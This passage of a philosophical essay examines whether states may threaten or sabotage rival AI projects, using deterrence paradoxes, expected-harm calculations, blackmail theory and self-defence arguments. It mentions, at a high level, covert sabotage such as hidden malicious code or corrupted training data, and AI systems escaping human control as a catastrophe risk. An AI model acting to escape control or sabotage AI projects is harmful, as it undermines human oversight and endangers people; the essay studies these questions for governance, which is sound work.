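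This seems the best way to save the premise, although a vague threat gives less warning. On Dworkin's account of legitimate threats, the government is entitled to the drunk driver's money partly because he knew about the policy. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if other communication fails, a rival can learn from early acts of sabotage that it has gone too far. That might be acceptable if the first act is mild and reversible, but not if it kills someone.

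A government could also announce a strict policy and secretly intend to make exceptions. This is a much smaller bluff than a nuclear bluff, because the government would carry out its threat in most cases. But rivals may test it repeatedly. The first time a harmless project crossed the line without consequences, everyone would learn that there were exceptions, and rivals would start trying to make their own projects look harmless. The government might then be tempted to automate its threat, for example by hiding malicious code in a rival's computers that would activate whenever a training run exceeded a certain size. This would make the threat very credible, but the code couldn't distinguish a training run for weapons from one for weather forecasts.

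### When sabotage could start a war

A government that intends to sabotage a nuclear power's AI project may not intend a war, but it has to accept some chance that the rival will fight back. Wildeford and Delaney argue that this risk could deter the saboteur. They note that the United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and they expect a missile strike on a data centre to be even more dangerous.

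The calculation is easy on the scale used for Gauthier's deterrer, where 1 is the outcome in which the rival gives way and 0 is general war. Suppose that she values letting the project proceed at 0.4 and successful sabotage at 0.8. The sabotage is worth less than 1 because it leaves her with a hostile rival. Let *w* be the chance that it leads to general war, and assume for now that it otherwise succeeds. Sabotage is then worth 0.8(1 − *w*), so it serves her interests only if

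0.8(1 − *w*) > 0.4,

which means that *w* must be below 0.5.

The limit is lower if sabotage may fail. Let *e* be the chance that it works when there is no war, and suppose that a failed attempt leaves the deterrer with 0.4, as if she had done nothing. Sabotage is worth (1 − *w*)(0.4 + 0.4*e*), which beats doing nothing only if *w* is below *e*/(1 + *e*). That limit is a third if sabotage works half the time, and about 9 per cent if it works one time in ten. So doubts about whether sabotage works make her less willing to risk a war, and her threats less believable.

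When the chance of war is above the limit, Gauthier's paradox returns. Suppose again that sabotage always works, but that it has a 60 per cent chance of leading to war. Carrying out the threat is then worth 0.32, which is worse than letting the project proceed. But suppose the threat would reduce the chance that the rival goes ahead from 50 to 20 per cent. Without the threat she can expect 0.7, as in the earlier example. With it she can expect 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.32, or about 0.86. So forming the intention is worthwhile for her even though carrying it out wouldn't be. The same is true whenever the threat brings the chance that the rival goes ahead below about 44 per cent.

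The rival has the same difficulty. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit itself in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. But once its data centres were destroyed, it would gain little by starting a nuclear war over them, so a rational government might not be able to intend this either. The saboteur will go ahead if she doesn't believe the threat of retaliation, since *w* will seem low to her, but she probably won't if she does believe it. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American warning about cyberattacks to show that vague threats work, but the same warning may also deter the sabotage they have in mind.

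The numbers depend heavily on how bad it seems to let the project proceed. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also say that leaders who see superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also less likely to take its dangers seriously. But they think that both countries might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if a rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) similarly says that governments could consider a risk of nuclear war worth taking to avoid a threat to their survival as sovereign states. On the scale above, such a government might value letting the project proceed at only 0.1, and it would then be in its interests to run an almost 88 per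 cent risk of war.

Leaders of such a government would be considering only their own country. A war would also kill people in the rival's country and in countries with no part in the quarrel, so the risk that is right to take may be very different from the risk that serves the deterrer's interests. Suppose that general war would kill 2 billion of the world's 8 billion people, and that sabotage without a war would stop the project and harm nobody. Suppose also that the project's only danger is that the rival will dominate the deterrer's country, and that this would be as bad as 40 million deaths. By the test of expected harm, sabotage is then right only if the chance that it leads to war is below 2 per cent.

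If the project instead has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, letting it proceed would kill 1.6 billion people on average, and sabotage would kill fewer as long as the chance of war is below 80 per cent. The deterrer's own limit is lower, at 50 per cent, because she counts a general war as the worst thing that could happen to her country. But 6 billion people elsewhere would survive that war, and hardly any of them would survive an AI catastrophe.

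With the deterrer's own values still at 0.4 and 0.8, the paradoxes that can arise are as follows.

| Chance of war | Danger is dominance | Danger is loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Neither | Neither |
| 20% | Kavka's | Neither |
| 60% | Both | Gauthier's |

At a 20 per cent chance of war, if the danger is dominance, sabotage is in the deterrer's interests but would kill 400 million people on average to prevent something as bad as 40 million deaths. She can easily intend to carry out the threat because she wants to, but she would be intending something very wrong. Forming that intention would reduce the expected harm only if it cut the chance of the rival going ahead by more than nine tenths, say from 50 per cent to under 5. A threat that deterred less than that would simply be wrong, with no paradox. At a 60 per cent chance of war, if the danger is loss of control, carrying out the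 threat might be right but against the deterrer's interests, so the rival may not believe she would do it.

Many people would reject an 80 per cent limit, even to prevent a one-in-five chance of extinction. Most of the people killed in the war would be bystanders, and the deterrer would have helped to cause their deaths rather than failing to prevent them. If she therefore counted those deaths double, the limit would fall to 40 per cent, and a 60 per cent chance of war would raise both paradoxes again. The limit also depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to learn to make AI systems do what people intend, and how valuable a future shared with China would be. Delaney says that reasonable people differ greatly on all three.

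Leaders would also have to estimate the chance of war, which might be high partly because of misunderstanding. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the scheme works only if the countries involved already believe in it, and that, as with nuclear weapons, there may always be "someone who doesn't get the word". A government that thinks of training an AI system as ordinary business would probably see an attack on its data centres as the start of a war, not as the enforcement of a rule.

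They don't conclude that states should give up deterrence, because a race to AGI would also make nuclear war more likely and they can't say which risk is greater. Deterrence might slow AI development while people work out how to make it safe, but it might also encourage countries to build AI systems designed to overpower an adversary, and mistakes with those would be dangerous. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both under sabotage threats and if the United States races ahead with a national project, medium under something like today's light regulation, and low under an international agreement to halt.

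The country building the AI can also make sabotage less attractive by making its own success less frightening. Patell and Guest propose that the United States show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. For example, it could make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern its AI systems. If this raised the value of letting the project proceed from 0.4 to 0.6, sabotage would serve the rival's interests only if the chance of war was below 25 per cent. Patell and Guest acknowledge that a promise that binds a government today may not bind it once AI has made it far more powerful, and that a government's intentions can change with its leaders. But they think the promises needn't be completely convincing, because a rival that is already unsure whether AI will bring dominance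 may need only a little reassurance to decide against a war. Such promises would not reassure a rival whose main fear is that the Americans will lose control of their AI.

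## Whether a justified act may also be threatened

A government that threatens a rival's AI project only with sabotage it would be right to carry out intends nothing wrong. But a threat is also a way of getting someone to do something, and it can be wrong to use one even when you are entitled to carry it out. For example, a landlord may be free to end a tenancy whenever she likes, but it is wrong for her to threaten to end it unless the tenant stops going to a certain church.

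Dworkin listed four possible views about whether a state may use nuclear weapons and whether it may threaten to. He knew of nobody who held that a state may use them but may not threaten to. That view would be strange about nuclear weapons but is less strange about sabotage, because in blackmail it seems wrong to threaten an act that is itself permissible.

### Why blackmail is wrong

Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, starts from the rule that threatening an act is normally permissible if and only if doing it is permissible. He thinks the rule has two kinds of exception.

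| | Permissible to threaten | Wrong to threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible to do | Ordinary bargaining | Blackmail |
| Wrong to do | Nuclear deterrence, perhaps | Extortion |

His main example is a man who learns that an acquaintance is cheating on his wife. Most people think the man may tell the wife, but that it would be wrong for him to demand $10,000 to keep quiet. The demand is also a crime.

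Some explanations concern what would happen if blackmail were legal. The legal scholar Richard Epstein imagined a firm called Blackmail, Inc., which would advertise for embarrassing secrets and then coach its victims in hiding them so that they kept paying. This may be a good reason for a law, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with a single demand from someone who found out by accident. James Lindgren thought the blackmailer is bargaining with somebody else's chips, since the wife is the one with an interest in knowing. George Fletcher stressed the power the blackmailer gains over his victim, because he can always demand more. Joel Feinberg concluded that if the blackmailer is free to tell or stay silent, he is also free to charge for his silence.

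Berman's own explanation is that the demand is evidence about the person who makes it. The man is offering to do wrong for money if he believes that the wife ought to know, and threatening to do wrong if he believes that she ought not to be told. Berman thinks it is usually the second, because people willing to sell their silence have rarely thought hard enough to conclude that they ought to speak.

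On this account, telling the wife can be permissible in general but wrong for this man, so it is wrong for him to threaten to tell her. *The Morality of Blackmail* also argues that threatening to release harmful information is almost never wrong unless releasing it would be wrong too. If so, perhaps a threat is permissible when the threatened act is after all, but we have to judge the act as this particular person would do it, for his own reasons.

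### Whether threatening sabotage is like blackmail

Berman also discusses an activist who threatens to expose a secretly gay congressman unless he stops supporting a law against gay people. This demand doesn't suggest bad faith, because the activist's reason for exposing him is his hypocrisy, which largely disappears if he changes his position. By contrast, the husband's paying $10,000 does nothing for his wife.

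A demand to stop a dangerous AI project is like the demand on the congressman. If the rival stops, the reason for sabotage disappears. But the deterrer might instead demand a share of the profits from a project that its makers can't control, and threaten to wreck it if they don't pay. If they pay, the project will be as dangerous as before. She will have sold the safety of everyone else in the world, which is bargaining with other people's chips. Her offer also suggests that she never believed the project was dangerous.

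If the danger is that a rival will use its AI system to dominate other countries, they may reasonably demand a share of control over it. Giving them real control would make the rival less able to dominate them, which would remove at least part of the reason for sabotage.

Inspections are a harder case. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI's essay objects that this is circular, because a state can't threaten a project for crossing a red line if it needs inspections to see whether the project has crossed it. The state would have to threaten things that have no clear connection with dangerous AI, which the essay calls blackmail. The demand seems fair, since an inspection might show that there is no reason for sabotage, but it is wrong to threaten to destroy something that, for all the deterrer knows, is harmless.

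The landlord's threat is wrong for a different reason. She is using her power over the tenant's home to stop him from going to church, which he has a right to do. The philosopher Daniel Farrell holds in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence* that we may threaten people to prevent them from wronging us, but not to keep them from doing what they have a right to do. On this view, a threat against an AI project is a lawful warning if the project would wrong others, and something closer to the landlord's threat if it wouldn't. Those who call such threats "unilateral and coercive" and those who call them self-defence disagree partly about whether the project would wrong others.

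A state that has a right to continue its project also has a right that nobody sabotage it, so sabotaging it is usually wrong. But sabotage may be justified as the lesser evil. During a wildfire, a fire crew may demolish a farmer's barn if this is the only way to save a village. It may also warn him that it will do so unless he clears out his hay within the hour. He has a right to keep hay in his barn, but he is better off with the warning. The crew may not treat him as a wrongdoer, though, and if he loses the hay, the village owes him compensation. Similarly, if a developer has done nothing wrong but its project turns out to be dangerous, other states may warn it to stop, but they should help pay for what it gives up. A reckless developer has a much weaker claim to such help.

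### Quinn on the right to threaten

The American philosopher Warren Quinn (1985) argued in *Right To Threaten and the Right To Punish* that punishment is fundamentally a practice of making threats to protect ourselves, and that we have a right to punish because we have a right to make these threats. This reverses the view suggested so far, that a threat is justified only if the act is.

Quinn's argument relies on an imaginary machine that automatically inflicts a penalty on anyone who commits a certain offence. Nobody can switch it off once it is on. Installing it seems to be a form of self-protection, like putting spikes on top of a wall, and anyone who knows about it can avoid the penalty by not committing the offence. Quinn thinks that if we may install the machine, we may also threaten the same penalty and inflict it ourselves.

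Larry Alexander had used a similar argument with fewer limits, requiring only that the act be wrong and that potential wrongdoers have notice of the penalty. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, notes that this would allow a town to set up a machine gun to fire at trespassers on the courthouse lawn, if it advertised the gun adequately. Alexander accepted this implication. Quinn's version ties the penalty to the right of self-defence, but Finkelstein thinks it still permits too much. For example, someone may kill a rapist to prevent a rape, but death is too severe a punishment for rape.

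She and Farrell object to reasoning from the machine to the person. Installing the machine takes one decision, while making a threat and carrying it out takes two. Farrell imagines that you are on a desert island with one other man, and threaten to kill him if he tries to kill you. He tries and fails, and then has such a complete change of heart that you know he will never be dangerous again. The machine would kill him anyway, but you can still choose, and killing him would no longer protect anyone. Farrell thinks you could justify killing him only by saying that he deserves to die, which isn't an argument from self-protection.

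Even if Quinn's argument were sound, it would not justify nuclear retaliation against cities, because the people who live there have not committed the offence. It might permit a state to wreck an empty data centre after its rival has ignored a warning and finished a dangerous system. If Farrell is right, the state also needs a forward-looking reason, such as preventing the next project.

### Farrell on self-defence

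Farrell's own defence of deterrent violence begins with the principle that if someone knowingly and wrongfully forces a choice between harm to himself and harm to you, you may choose harm to him, as long as it is roughly proportional to the harm you would suffer. This explains ordinary self-defence and some punishment. If letting an attacker go unpunished would make other people more likely to attack you, he has made you less safe, and you may punish him enough to restore the safety you had before.

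A threat can then justify going further. Suppose that the principle alone would allow you to imprison the attacker for six months, but deterring him from a second attack would take two years, and you had warned him that you would imprison him for that long. Farrell thinks you may carry out the threat, because the attacker knew that if he attacked, you would have to do so or lose your credibility.

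The attacker can reasonably reply that you put your own credibility at stake by making the threat. Farrell answers that if decent people could make threats but never enforce them, nobody would believe them after the first time. Either innocent people must face a higher risk of attack, or their attackers must face a higher risk of punishment. It is fairer to put the risk on those who can avoid it by behaving well.

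On this argument, a threat can justify an act only within limits. The punishment can't exceed what you would have been justified in doing to prevent the offence directly, and it must still protect someone. A government might use the argument to defend sabotage that would only delay a dangerous project, by saying that its next warning would otherwise have no effect. It couldn't use the argument against a harmless project that had crossed a red line, because the project's owners would have wronged nobody.

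The argument is also weaker if the government attacks one country's project mainly to frighten another country. Finkelstein says that violence against someone needs a justification that applies to that person, not just an appeal to the general benefits of the practice. Quinn also denied that deterring others is enough to justify punishing an aggressor, since this would use him as a means, though Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, disagrees. If a great power bombed a small country's data centre to frighten another great power, the small country could fairly ask what it had done to deserve the attack.

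### What a warning adds

Finkelstein points out that nobody has to warn an attacker before defending themselves. But if a warning would stop the attacker, it is usually wrong to use force without warning him first. For the same reason, a state that sabotages a project without warning may be using force unnecessarily.

The drawback is that a warned rival can prepare. Let *m* be the chance that a warning makes the rival stop, *e* the chance that sabotage works without a warning, and *f* the lower chance that it works after one. Giving a warning first is more likely to end the project if

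*m* + (1 − *m*)*f* > *e*,

or, rearranged, if *m* > (*e* − *f*)/(1 − *f*). If a warning would cut the chance of successful sabotage from 50 to 30 per cent, it is worth giving as long as it has more than about a 29 per cent chance of persuading the rival. If it would cut the chance from 90 to 10 per cent, it has to be about 89 per cent likely to work. (These figures are slightly too demanding, because they ignore the harm that sabotage would do, which a successful warning avoids.)

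A warning may also make people more liable to be harmed if they carry on, but not by itself. A mugger who announces that he will hit anyone who walks down his street gains no right to hit them. An official's warning isn't enough either. Under an old common-law rule that Finkelstein discusses, people could use deadly force against a suspected felon who ran away after a warning. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) the US Supreme Court limited this to police officers with good reason to think that the suspect endangers others. The danger seems to justify the shooting more than the warning does.

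A warning that explains how an AI system could escape control can remove the developer's excuse that it sincerely believed the system was safe, if the developer can't rebut the explanation. A warning that only sets a deadline gives the developer no information about the danger. A warning to a government or chief executive doesn't make the night guard any more liable, because the guard doesn't receive it.

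Covert sabotage seems to require no threat. If a training run fails because someone has corrupted the data, the engineers may think they made a mistake and start again. According to MIRI's essay, an escalation ladder is useful partly because it gives the rival a chance to back down, but a rival would not back down in response to sabotage it mistook for a software bug.

Still, a state can announce a policy while hiding how it enforces it. Passengers know they must buy a ticket even if the inspectors wear ordinary clothes. A state could similarly announce which projects it will disable, explain why and offer talks, without revealing which computers it has broken into. This is much more defensible than sabotage nobody expected. But the state would eventually have to admit what it had done, since it can't compensate the owners of a harmless project while denying the sabotage.

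### A deterrer that is building the same thing

A drunk man who takes another drunk man's car keys may be doing some good, even if he then drives off himself. He has little standing to criticize the other man, but the roads are safer with one drunk driver than with two. A government racing to build superintelligence might defend its threats against rivals in the same way.

Suppose two countries will each finish an AI system, and each system has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 19 per cent. If the first country sabotages the second's project, the chance falls to 10 per cent. But it would also fall to 10 per cent if the first country gave up its own project, without any force. So the first country can't claim it needed force to achieve this reduction. It would have a much better case for sabotage once it had given up its own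 project and its rival had not.

It could argue that its own project is safer. If its system had only a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be 11.8 per cent. Stopping its own project would reduce this only to 10 per cent, while stopping the rival's would reduce it to 2 per cent. The difference is real if the figures are right, but developers tend to trust their own safety measures more than other people's, so the country should want someone else to check them.

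If the danger is dominance, a racing deterrer is in a worse position. Sabotaging its rival improves its own chance of dominating, and the rival may be racing only because it fears this. Farrell's principle protects people who must choose between harms because of someone else's wrongful conduct. A state that helped create the choice through its own bid for dominance can't rely on the principle so easily.

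Berman's point about evidence also applies to a government that says superintelligence is too dangerous for anyone to build while building it. Its conduct gives others a reason to doubt that it believes its own warning. It may believe the warning and think someone will build the system anyway. But then it should be willing to stop if its rivals do, and it can show that it is willing by offering to do so.

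### Two threats at once

As MIRI's essay points out, the United States and China would deter each other. Their conditional threats can both be justified, even though two people who fight can't normally both be acting in justified self-defence. During a drought, for example, two neighbours can each justifiably warn the other that they will put out any bonfire they see, because neither is entitled to light one. If both light bonfires anyway, each may put out the other's, though each also ought to put out their own.

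Two states' threats to disable each other's attempts to build an uncontrollable AI could be compatible, as long as each state accepts that it is bound by the rule it enforces. If one state then sabotaged the other's project with good reason, the other would have no right to retaliate. Each government would have to accept this about its own projects, and it is hard to imagine either saying so in public.

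The threats are incompatible if each state means that it may build the system and the other may not. At least one of them must then be wrong, unless the projects differ in some relevant way. Being first or more confident of one's own good intentions doesn't seem relevant, since the other state could say the same.

### Threats on behalf of an agreement

A group of states might instead agree to stop building such systems, inspect one another, and disable any project that breaks the agreement. A state that makes a threat on behalf of the group is bound by the same ban, which makes its belief in the danger more credible. The agreement can also set the limits in advance and let accused states respond to the evidence before anyone acts.

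A state that hasn't signed is a harder case, because it has broken no promise. If all the shops in a town but one agree to close on Sundays, they may not smash the windows of the one that stays open. If they agree not to store explosives in their cellars, they may well be entitled to remove the explosives from a shop that refused to sign, because storing them there was already wrong. So the agreement doesn't give its members a right to attack an outsider's project, and they still have to show that the project would wrong other people.

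An agreement that binds every country equally can still be unfair. If all countries stop today, the country that is ahead keeps its lead, and a poorer country may lose its only chance of catching up. It could reasonably suspect that the others care more about their own position than about safety. MIRI's essay suggests combining threats with inducements and credible assurances that countries will share the benefits of AI. Paying an outsider to stop could make sabotage unnecessary, and if the outsider had done nothing wrong, the members would owe it something anyway.
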